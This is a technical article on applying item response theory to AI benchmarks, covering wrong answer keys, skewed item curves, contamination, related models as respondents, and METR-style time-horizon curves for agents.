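If the key to a multiple-choice item is wrong, strong models are marked wrong for choosing the right answer. Weak models that guess still match the key sometimes, so the curve falls as ability rises. The skewed curves never fall, so a single wrong key is fairly easy to tell from skew if the panel includes models strong enough to choose the right answer.

Wrong keys are harder to recognise in pooled data. Suppose an evaluator fits one curve to a group of equally difficult items that have no answer options, and each key has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the items with correct keys follow a logistic curve with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the average success rate follows 0.95 times that curve. An automatic grader that rejects 5% of correct answers at random would have the same effect on a single item.

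Suppose the evaluator assumes that success eventually reaches 100% and fits an LPE curve. The table uses the LPE curve that matches the true one at θ = −1, 0 and 2. It has an exponent of about 2.6 and a discrimination of 1.07.

| Ability θ | True success rate | Fitted LPE curve |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| −1 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
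| 3 | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 99.6% |

Up to θ = 2 the curves differ by at most about 2 points, and the evaluator might conclude that the items have two or three steps when they have only one. The mistake also affects ability estimates. At θ = 4, a failure pulls the estimate down with a strength of 1.06 under the fitted curve and 0.07 under the true one, so the evaluator would penalize a strong model about 16 times too heavily for disagreeing with a wrong answer key.

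More answers from very strong models would help, since at θ = 4 the true curve predicts about five failures in 100 answers and the fitted curve predicts about one. But the best evidence is where the failures occur. Wrong keys concentrate them in a few items that nearly every strong model fails, while skew spreads them over all the items.

Even a few failures on the same item can be evidence that its answer key is wrong. Suppose strong models fail a sound but skewed item 10% of the time, always fail an item with a wrong key, and make their errors independently. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator gives the key a 5% chance of being wrong. This rises to 34% after one strong model fails, 84% after two and 98% after three. These numbers are too high because language models often share mistakes.

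*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied this idea to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, a model picks the best of several responses. The other three are factual multiple-choice tests. The panel had 114 models from 2023 to 2026, chosen so that no two had nearly identical patterns of right and wrong answers.

They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models generally did better. Then they held these abilities fixed and fitted two versions of the 4PL to every item, one with an upper limit of 1 and one with an upper limit of 0. If an item fits the second version better, where the probability of success falls towards zero as ability grows, its answer key may be wrong.

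This works better than reading the upper limit from an ordinary 4PL fit. On one item with a wrong key, the ordinary fit gave a limit of 0.73, which suggests a sound item that strong models sometimes get wrong. In fact, the answers followed a falling curve, but the fitting procedure converged on a worse solution.

The method flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and then judge the keys. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no objectively better answer, it judged 95% of the keys wrong. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the panel, so these figures measure agreement among strong models as well as errors in the keys.

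Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks. For example, a rule might mark a response as better because it met a formal requirement, even though the other response served the user better. Other errors came from older benchmarks whose answers nobody had rechecked.

Detecting blatant key errors takes far fewer respondents than detecting skew, because a wrong key reverses an item's curve while skew only bends it slightly. When Land and Bikel cut the panel to 57 models, 97% of the 100 most suspicious items still had wrong keys, and with 29 models the figure was 90%.

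The method confuses wrong keys with very tempting wrong options. It flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked. Land and Bikel think weaker models answered these six almost at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. In the nominal response model, this happens when a wrong option has a higher slope than the right one. Right/wrong scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows the subject has to read the question.

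An upper limit below one is much weaker evidence than a falling curve. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used neural networks to estimate 4PL parameters for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, and called each item's upper limit its "feasibility". Average feasibility was lowest for TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, and second lowest for GPQA Diamond. They interpret this as a sign of badly designed questions.

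Difficulty is a more likely explanation. The three hardest benchmarks also have the lowest feasibility, and across all 11 benchmarks the rankings by difficulty and by low feasibility correlate at 0.95. With only 12 models, an item that few of them could solve looks much the same whether it is flawed or just hard. Evaluators who dropped items with low feasibility would mostly be dropping the hardest ones.

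Model fit isn't enough to tell these explanations apart either. *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory* (Verkuilen and Johnson, 2024) describes a set of intelligence questions on which the 3PL, the 4PL and Molenaar's skewed model all had problems. The LPE model and a logistic curve with an upper limit but no guessing floor both seemed reasonable. In Fei and colleagues' study, adding an upper limit to the 3PL didn't clearly improve predictions of held-out answers. Wrong answer keys may still matter a great deal for a few items, even if accounting for them doesn't improve the average fit by much.

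### Several skills on one scale

Skew can also appear when a test's easy and hard items rely on different skills. In *Approximating multidimensionality with asymmetric unidimensional IRT models*, Liao, Bolt and Kim derive this result mathematically, test it in simulations and find the predicted pattern in a literacy screening test from Virginia.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that easy items require recall and hard items require reasoning. Respondents at the low end of the ability scale differ mainly in recall, because hardly anyone there can solve the reasoning items, while those at the high end differ mainly in reasoning. For each unit of ability, let recall rise by one unit below zero and half a unit above it, and let reasoning rise by half a unit below zero and one unit above it. Each item's curve is symmetric in the skill it requires, with a = 1.5.

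| Item | Units of ability from 1% to 50% | Units of ability from 50% to 99% | Apparent skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, needs recall (b = −1) | 3.1 | 5.1 | Positive |
| Hard, needs reasoning (b = 1) | 5.1 | 3.1 | Negative |

The easy item nears its ceiling slowly because recall improves slowly at the upper end of the scale. The hard item rises from its floor slowly for a similar reason. This could also help explain why the five hardest skewed items in the Brazilian mathematics exam all had negative skew, though nobody has tested that.

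To tell whether skew comes from mixed skills or from the steps within an item, an analyst can estimate ability separately from the recall items and the reasoning items. This should remove skew caused by mixing the skills but not skew caused by the steps. Each skill needs enough items over a wide range of difficulty, which is a problem if all the recall items are easy.

Mixed skills skew an item's curve only when the balance of skills changes along the ability scale. Suppose models of equal overall ability differ in how well they do on an item, and the differences are symmetric and have the same spread at every ability. Averaging over these models makes a logistic curve flatter but leaves it symmetric.

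Language models do differ in this way. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven right answers in total, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

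Their statistical model places language models and items on a shared map. The log-odds of success equal the language model's overall performance plus the item's easiness, minus the distance between them on the map. Items that suit the same language models therefore end up close together.

Some clusters on this map have little to do with skill. The items in one navigation task fell into two groups, 145 whose right answer is "No" and 105 whose right answer is "Yes". Two versions of the model Mistral 7B had almost the same score on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the right answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

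In a separate experiment with 18 models, this kind of clustering was stronger when the evaluator scored option letters than when it scored option text. An apparent second skill may therefore be a preference for certain answers that depends partly on the scoring format. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of answer preferences, two models whose totals differed by 14 right answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings.

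These preferences would skew an item's curve if they changed with ability, for instance if weak models favoured "No" and strong ones didn't. An evaluator can check for this by shuffling the options or rewording a question so that the right answer changes from "No" to "Yes". Luo and colleagues didn't test for skew. Their map uses symmetric curves with equal discrimination, so some distances on it could reflect curve shapes that the statistical model can't represent.

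### Items that favour some models

An item shows differential item functioning when respondents of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups. For AI models, the most worrying example is contamination, in which some models saw an item and its answer during training.

The effect on the curve depends on which models saw the answer. If 10% of models at every ability have memorised it, the curve has a floor of 10%, as it would if models could guess. On an item without answer options, where lucky guesses are rare, such a floor may be a sign of memorisation. If memorisation is more common among stronger models, perhaps because they are newer and trained on more data, it gives models a second way to answer correctly that becomes more common as ability rises. This can give the curve negative skew.

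Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing rates as a possible sign of contamination. In their results, HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write code, had a higher average guessing rate than GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. Luck can't explain that, but either contamination or the choice of models could. Only four of the 12 models were deliberately weak, and an item that these four happened to do well on would also seem to have a high guessing rate.

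Wrong keys provide a cleverer test of whether a model has learned a benchmark's answers, because such a model will reproduce the mistakes. Land and Bikel looked at reward models, which score other models' responses for use in training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the suspect keys on the benchmarks that compare responses, while its peers matched 38%. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the answers alone can't show which.

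Skew and differential functioning are easy to confuse. Suppose an item follows the same negative log-log curve for all models, with a = 1 and b = 0. Older models have abilities near −1 and newer ones near 1. For each group, an analyst approximates the curve with a logistic curve that matches its height and slope at the group's average ability.

| Group | Apparent discrimination | Apparent difficulty |
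|---|---|---|
| Older models (θ near −1) | 2.9 | −0.09 |
| Newer models (θ near 1) | 1.2 | 0.32 |

The item seems harder for newer models than for older models of the same ability, and it seems to measure the newer ones less sharply, even though one curve applies to all the models. Conversely, if an item really is harder for newer models and the analyst fits one curve to both groups, the curve will rise too slowly at the top.

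Wallin and Huang try to estimate group differences without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. In their model, the probability of success for a respondent in group k on item j is

F(θ − dⱼ − δⱼₖ)

where F is a skewed curve, dⱼ is the item's difficulty and δⱼₖ is the extra difficulty for that group. A penalty on the size of δⱼₖ sets it to exactly zero for most items. They warn that the remaining estimates may partly reflect a wrong choice of curve or ability distribution instead of a real group difference.

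The penalty is necessary because the data alone can't determine the group differences. If every item becomes one unit easier for a group and the group's ability drops by one unit, the predicted answers stay the same. The method therefore assumes that most items work the same way for every group. This is plausible if only a few items have leaked. But if a model has memorised a whole benchmark, no unaffected items remain for comparison, and contamination looks exactly like higher ability.

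The problem is easier when the groups of models are known and overlap in ability. An evaluator can then compare models of similar ability whose training data ended before and after the benchmark was published. If their success rates on an item differ, contamination is a possible cause. If the rates agree over a wide range of abilities and the curve is still lopsided, skew becomes more likely. The evaluator can also check for memorisation by testing the models on new items of the same type, or on new versions of the old items with different answers, since a model can't have memorised these.

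### Repair, drop or model

What an evaluator should do with an item depends on why its curve is lopsided. A wrong key needs correcting, and rescoring takes almost no work if the evaluator has saved the models' answers. The evaluator should rewrite or drop a question with several defensible answers. A leaked item can still be useful for testing models that never saw it, but models that did see it need a replacement item. If a test mixes skills, separate scores for each skill may be better than one scale.

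A skewed item is not defective. Many of the tasks people most want AI models to do involve several steps, so dropping skewed items would make a benchmark less realistic. In the certification test that Bolt and colleagues studied, the LPE model can account for the varying number of judgements, so no item has to be discarded.

Automatic filters are risky for this reason. Deleting all 874 items that Land and Bikel flagged would have removed about 166 that GPT-5.4 classified as sound. Land and Bikel instead recommend using the flags to decide which items people should review first.

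Distinguishing wrong keys from skew matters much more for estimating how reliable the best models are than for ranking models on a fixed test, since all the strong models usually lose the same point to a wrong key. In the worked example with 5% wrong keys, a model at θ = 4 fails 5.2% of the time, but only 0.2 percentage points of that are real failures. An evaluator who attributes the rest to skew would conclude that the model still has trouble with these tasks, when it has almost mastered them.

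## How language models differ from people as test-takers

Psychometricians fit item curves with methods designed for human examinees. A typical data set has thousands of respondents who took the test independently, whose abilities roughly follow a bell curve, and who answered each item once. Panels of AI models usually differ in all these ways. But researchers can also collect evidence from models that they can't get from people, such as hundreds of fresh attempts at the same item, so skew in an item's curve could be harder or easier to detect with models than with people.

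### Few models, many items

AI benchmarks usually have far more items than respondents, unlike human exams. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits a 2PL model to the responses of 192 language models to 5,255 prompts, counting a safe response as a correct answer. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates the difficulty of most of its items from only 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters.

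Adding items improves the estimate of each model's ability but does little to improve the estimate of any one item's curve, which depends on the respondents who answered that item. In simulations from *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the uncertainty in items' difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many models.

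*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions, using answers simulated under three common IRT models with item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few respondents or their abilities weren't normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 respondents too few to recover item parameters well. Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluators simulate answers from their own fitted model and check whether the method recovers the parameters they put in, which for an asymmetric model would also include an exponent for skew.

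Some panels are much larger. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that chooses each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. The paper reports calibrating the items on 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark, all from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and compares this with two earlier projects that used 102 and 395 models. Thousands of respondents would be enough to detect strong skew in a human test, but the models on a public leaderboard are not all independent of one another.

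### Related models

Many models on such leaderboards are modified versions of the same few base models, so they may share strengths and mistakes. IRT already allows for agreement that ability explains, such as two strong models both solving most easy items. The problem arises when two models from the same family agree on an item more often than two unrelated models of equal ability would.

A standard approximation shows the cost. If n answers have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about

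n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Ten models from one family with ρ = 0.2 are worth 3.6 independent models, so a panel of 100 models in ten such families is worth about 36.

Takayama and Shimizu found signs that related models resemble each other in 6,544 model entries for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. When they compared estimated ability with the average probability that models gave to the right answer, the points for high school government and politics fell into several curved bands, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when they gave more weight to items with higher discrimination. But they point out that the 2PL's estimation equation forces this result, so the merging doesn't show that the families answer alike.

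AI agents can be related through their software as well as their models. Bulut analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. Each run combined a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and manages its attempts. Thirty-nine runs used the same scaffold. In the 35 runs with enough overlap between models and scaffolds to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 14%, though both figures are imprecise. Running the same model in another scaffold therefore adds a respondent with similar ability, which provides little information about an item's curve at other ability levels.

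Calibration can still be useful even though models in the same family resemble one another. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then tested the method on that family. With the strictest stopping rule, the mean error in ability was 0.091, against 0.084 for a random split. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones, the error rose to 0.126.

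These errors are differences between ability estimates from a short test and from the full set of items. Both estimates use the same fitted curves, so an error in the curves' shape could affect both without showing up in the difference between them. As a more independent check, Li and colleagues also predicted the models' raw accuracy. The mean error of those predictions rose from 3.2 percentage points to 4.4 in both of the harder tests.

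### Abilities that don't follow a bell curve

Non-normal ability distributions are common in human data too. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted flexible distributions to 504 data sets from 273 studies and found skewness, heavy tails, flat stretches and occasionally several peaks. Panels of language models have the additional problem that they aren't random samples from any population. An evaluator who wants to cover a wide range of ability may choose models spaced evenly from weak to strong.

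Evenly spaced abilities can make a symmetric item look skewed if the evaluator assumes a normal distribution. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and an item has a symmetric logistic curve with a = 3 and b = 2. The evaluator moves every model to the point on a normal scale with the same percentile. This stretches both ends of the scale, where a normal distribution has few respondents. The probability of a correct answer now rises from 10% to 50% over 0.41 units and from 50% to 90% over 0.73, so the item looks positively skewed. An easy item with b = −2 would look negatively skewed to the same degree.

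Skew that changes sign between easy and hard items may therefore indicate a problem with the scale. Mixed skills can also produce such a change, although the signs were reversed in the earlier example with recall and reasoning.

Clustered abilities also make it hard to determine a curve's shape. If half the models are close to θ = −1.5 and the other half are close to θ = 1.5, the evaluator effectively sees only two points on each curve. A logistic curve and a two-parameter skewed curve can both pass through these points exactly. Adding models to either cluster makes the estimates of the two points more precise but doesn't show the shape between or beyond them.

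### Why a wide range of ability helps

Models on a leaderboard span a far wider range of ability than pupils in one school grade. The 166 runs that Bulut studied solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks. A wide range puts many respondents in the tails of an item's curve, where answers help little in estimating ability but are very useful for estimating the curve's skew.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's ability is θ = ln(h), so that each doubling of h adds about 0.69 to θ, and a model solves a certain item with probability

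2^(−1/h)

This is a negative log-log curve, so it has strong positive skew. The logistic curve with the same height and slope at 50% is 1/(1 + h^(−1.386)). If the true probability of success is P and the logistic one is Q, each answer provides on average

P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

of evidence for the true curve. The unit is the nat, and 2.3 nats make the answers ten times as probable under the true curve as under the logistic one. The table assumes that the evaluator knows each model's ability.

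| h | Success on the true curve | Success on the logistic curve | Evidence per answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.4% | 5.3% | 0.0402 |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | 12.8% | 0.0229 |
| 1/2 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 70.7% | 72.3% | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 87.2% | 0.0042 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 94.7% | 0.0077 |

With equal numbers of answers at all seven levels, the average is about 0.011 nats per answer. A hundred answers then give 1.1 nats, a Bayes factor of about 3, meaning the answers are about three times as probable under the true curve as under the logistic one. This is an upper bound, because in practice the evaluator would fit the logistic curve to the data. The best-fitting logistic curve reduces the evidence to 0.0067 nats per answer and the Bayes factor for 100 answers to about 2.

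The two weakest levels provide about four fifths of the evidence in the table. The next table shows how much data is needed to reach a Bayes factor of 10 in different circumstances. Every row except the second uses the original logistic curve. In the third row, both curves have the same known guessing floor.

| Circumstances | Evidence per answer (nats) | Answers needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
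| All seven ability levels | 0.011 | 210 |
| All seven levels, logistic curve refitted | 0.0067 | 340 |
| All seven levels, guessing floor of 25% | 0.0027 | 860 |
| Only h = 1/2, 1 and 2 | 0.0008 | 2,800 |

A panel with a narrow range of ability needs about 13 times as many answers as one with the full range, which is partly why tests for skew need such large samples when the test-takers are people. Guessing raises the number of answers needed about fourfold, because lucky guesses obscure the difference between a 0.4% and a 5.3% chance of knowing the answer. Items without answer options are therefore better for studying skew. If an item had negative skew, most of the evidence would instead come from the strongest models.

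Evaluators who want stable estimates often discard some of this evidence. Li and colleagues removed items that more than 95% of models answered correctly. They also removed the weakest 0.1% of models, because their answers destabilised the fit. This is sensible for estimating ability with few items, but the easy items would show most clearly how a curve approaches its ceiling.

### Repeated attempts

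A person who has answered a question once may remember it, so their second attempt isn't independent of the first. A language model with fixed parameters doesn't remember earlier attempts if the evaluator starts a new session each time. The 340 answers in the example could then come from seven models making about 49 attempts each, which most evaluators can afford.

Repeated attempts measure how well one model does on one item, but an item's curve describes how success depends on ability across models. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated queries reduce noise without adding respondents. If a model has happened to learn the trick to an item, this will affect all 49 attempts.

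*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) handles this by including a correlation ρ between an AI's attempts at the same task that remains after accounting for the AI's ability and the task's difficulty. The approximation for related models applies here too. With ρ = 0.2, 20 attempts give as much information as about 4.2 independent answers, and 2,500 attempts give as much as just under 5. The limit is 1/ρ independent answers, however many attempts the AI makes.

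Evaluators would then need at least 70 unrelated models to get the equivalent of 340 independent answers, compared with 340 models if each made one attempt. In the earlier example where half the models solved an item 90% of the time and the other half 10%, ρ is 0.64, and the minimum rises to about 220. These figures assume ρ is the same at every level of ability. If models near the floor differ less, fewer would be enough.

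Repeated attempts help, but only to a limited extent. A moderate number of attempts by many different models is better than thousands by a few. Bulut also analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that works somewhat like this. Its leaderboard has 143 runs with five attempts at each task.

### Answer probabilities

For some models, an evaluator can read the model's probability for each answer option directly, without sampling. In principle this is ideal for studying the tails, because a 0.4% chance of success takes hundreds of attempts to measure by sampling but can be read off in one step.

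Takayama and Shimizu fit a single 2PL to both such probabilities and right/wrong answers. Both enter the same fitting criterion, so a probability of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a right answer. In one comparison from their simulations, the panel started with 100 respondents who had right/wrong answers, and adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right/wrong answers. Adding right/wrong respondents to a panel that already had probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier right/wrong answers the same weight as the probabilities.

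These simulations assume that a model's answer probability and its chance of being scored right have the same average. This assumption often fails in real data. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% and each of three wrong options 20%. Its probability score is 0.4, but if the evaluator always takes the most probable option, the model is scored right every time. As ability rises, the probability may climb smoothly while the right/wrong score jumps from 0 to 1. A skewed probability curve therefore doesn't imply a skewed curve for right answers, or vice versa.

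Takayama and Shimizu compared right/wrong answers with answer probabilities for 22 models that had both kinds of data. The right/wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. The gap in average scores mostly disappeared when they converted the probabilities into right/wrong answers by treating the most probable option as the model's answer. Different prompts may explain some of the remaining gap.

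A single ability scale also described some subjects much better than others. The largest common factor accounted for 64% of the variation between models on high school psychology items, but only 21% on high school mathematics items. In the mathematics test, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, so their estimated curves were flat and had no skew to measure.

Answer probabilities are also hardest to get for the models evaluators most want them for. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons before answering has no single answer probability to read at the start.

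### Training compute as an outside scale

An evaluator can make any single item's curve look symmetric by stretching or compressing parts of the ability scale, so a test for skew benefits from a scale that doesn't depend on the items. Researchers often know how much computation went into training a language model, and that amount can serve as such a scale. Human examinees have no obvious equivalent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a related measure, replacing ability with the logarithm of a model's size in a three-parameter logistic model (3PL) for benchmark scores.

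Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, have the largest data set of this kind. They used 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. They estimated each checkpoint's ability with logistic curves and found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

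θ ≈ A × log(compute) + B

Truong and colleagues fitted the line only to the final checkpoint for each model size, because they couldn't assign accurate compute figures to earlier ones. The slope A and the starting level B depend on the mixture of training data. The study compared 25 mixtures to predict from small models which mixture would give the best large one. With 50 questions per benchmark, their method predicted this as well as or better than traditional scaling laws on seven of the ten benchmarks. They found no useful trend on the other three, where the items were too similar in difficulty and discrimination.

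The straight line gives some support for using compute as a scale, but it doesn't show that the items have symmetric curves. Truong and colleagues assumed logistic curves to estimate ability. As in the idealised test discussed earlier, errors from skewed items can cancel within the range of a test, leaving the line nearly straight.

A more direct test would plot the success rate on each item against the logarithm of compute and compare how well symmetric and skewed curves fit, without estimating ability. If an item took two doublings of compute to rise from 10% to 50% and four more to reach 90%, its curve would be skewed on a scale that other researchers could reproduce. The models would have to be trained on the same data mixture, or the analysis would have to account for differences between mixtures, since better data can produce the same ability with less compute.

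The data also include fewer independent respondents than checkpoints. The 25 mixtures and 14 model sizes make 350 combinations, and each training run supplied between 6 and 30 checkpoints. Successive checkpoints from one run differ only by extra training, so they probably share many peculiarities.

Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation in which answer probabilities from two respondents were enough to estimate the items' curves accurately, while right/wrong answers required at least 64 respondents for similar accuracy in the simplest model. Every simulated probability differed from the logistic curve by only about one percentage point. Two points determine a logistic curve if the answers are already known to follow one, but they aren't enough to test whether the answers do.

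In a smaller study, they drew 2,500 answers from each of 12 models on 120 questions. They fitted a logistic curve to single attempts and calculated pass@k from it, which avoids the skew that pass@k would otherwise introduce. With 2,500 attempts, the sampling error at a 50% success rate is one percentage point, as in their simulation. But they fitted each curve to only eight models, and more attempts don't reduce the differences between models of equal ability.

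### Has anyone tested language models for skew?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare symmetric and skewed curves fitted to language models' answers to individual items. The research on skewed curves, including Wallin and Huang's, concerns human tests. Studies of AI models usually choose among logistic curves. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits logistic models with one, two and three parameters per item to the answers of about 100 open language models on two multilingual benchmarks.

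Li and colleagues found that their 3PL model's fit was good or acceptable on all five benchmarks. This is weak evidence about skew, because their main statistic is based on how often language models solve single items and pairs of items, and a curve can nearly match these frequencies while being wrong in its tails.

*EdgeBench* (2026) tracks the scores of AI agents as they spend more time on tasks and finds that a logistic curve in the logarithm of time fits better than three other S-shaped curves. One of these, the log-Gompertz, has the same shape as the negative log-log curve, but even it typically missed the scores by only 0.4 points out of 100. The scores are also averages over many tasks, plotted against working time, so like the ARC-AGI-3 scores they don't show whether any single item's curve is skewed.

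In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test. They collected 20 answers to each item from each of six models, ordered by their performance on the benchmark. For each item, they fitted a curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell from a weaker model to a stronger one. They flagged the item for review if the answers departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain. They repeated the analysis with three sets of models.

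| Benchmark | Share of items flagged, across the three sets of models |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48–58% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 27–32% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25–37% |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | 20–27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4–28% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4–8% |

On about half of the GPQA items, no rising curve fits these models well, so replacing the logistic curve with a skewed one would not help. The MATH figures are close to the 5% that the procedure could flag by chance, so MATH would be a better place to look for skew.

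Hu and colleagues didn't fit skewed curves, and their method spaces the six models equally, which is arbitrary. An evaluator could reuse their data to test for skew by placing models from one family according to the logarithm of their size. Each item has 120 answers, which in the worked example would give a Bayes factor of only about 2. But 100 items with the same skew would together give a log Bayes factor of about 80 nats, or about 17 nats after allowing for a correlation of 0.2 between repeated attempts, which is still a factor of more than 10 million. The test's weak point would be the scale, because misplacing one of the six models could make every item seem skewed.

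## A test on data: agents' success against task length

Researchers have compared symmetric and skewed curves on one set of AI data, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gives software tasks of very different lengths to agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and work through many steps. The curves describe whole agents instead of single items, and show how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer.

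### The time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

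METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the agent's slope. This is a 2PL with ability θ = ln h and difficulty b = ln t, except that the slope varies by agent rather than by item. Difficulty also comes from how long people take to do the task rather than from the agents' answers, so an analyst who accepts this scale can't transform it to make a curve look symmetric.

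The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Agents soon became too capable for the suite to measure well. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

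METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The comparisons of curve shape below all used the older task suites.

### A constant rate of failure

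Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. With a failure rate of λ,

P = exp(−λt)

and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln(2)/λ. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord's rationale is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

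This is a skewed item response curve in different notation. If θ = −ln(λ) and b = ln(t), then λt = exp(−(θ − b)), and

P = exp(−exp(−(θ − b)))

which is the negative log-log curve with a = 1, the limit of an item with very many required steps. An agent's ability is then how rarely it fails per minute, on a log scale. Choosing between Ord's curve and METR's amounts to choosing between positive skew and symmetry.

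Ord plotted his curve and METR's logistic over METR's results. He judged that his curve fitted some agents better and others worse, and that the two fitted about equally well overall, but he called for a formal comparison. His curve has one parameter per agent and METR's has two, so a similar fit counts somewhat in favour of his.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, Ord's curve is the negative log-log curve from the worked example in the previous section. The table shows the longest task the agent could do at each level of reliability, under this curve and under the logistic curve with the same height and slope at one hour (β = 1.386).

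| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 2 minutes 11 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 25 seconds |

For tasks between 15 minutes and two hours, the two success rates differ by at most about 3 percentage points. On an eight-hour task, the agent succeeds 0.4% of the time under the constant rate and 5.3% under the logistic, a factor of more than 13. For short tasks, the 99.9% horizons differ by a factor of nearly five.

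### A rate that falls on longer tasks

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

P = exp(−(λt)^κ)

In the notation above, this is exp(−exp(−κ(θ − b))), the negative log-log curve with slope κ. The failure rate is constant when κ = 1, but when κ is below 1, each extra minute adds less risk than the one before. For example, making a task ten times as long multiplies (λt)^κ by about 4 when κ = 0.6, compared with 10 when κ = 1.

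Hamilton (2026) found κ below 1 for people and for every AI model, at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but κ did not correlate with model size. In February Hamilton added METR's newer data. The λ of GPT-5 and Claude Opus then looked similar to that of people, but κ was still lower for people.

The table shows what these values mean for respondents who all have a one-hour horizon.

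| κ | Success on a 1-minute task | On a 1-hour task | On an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 98.9% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 98.3% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 94.2% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 85.9% | 50% | 22.4% |

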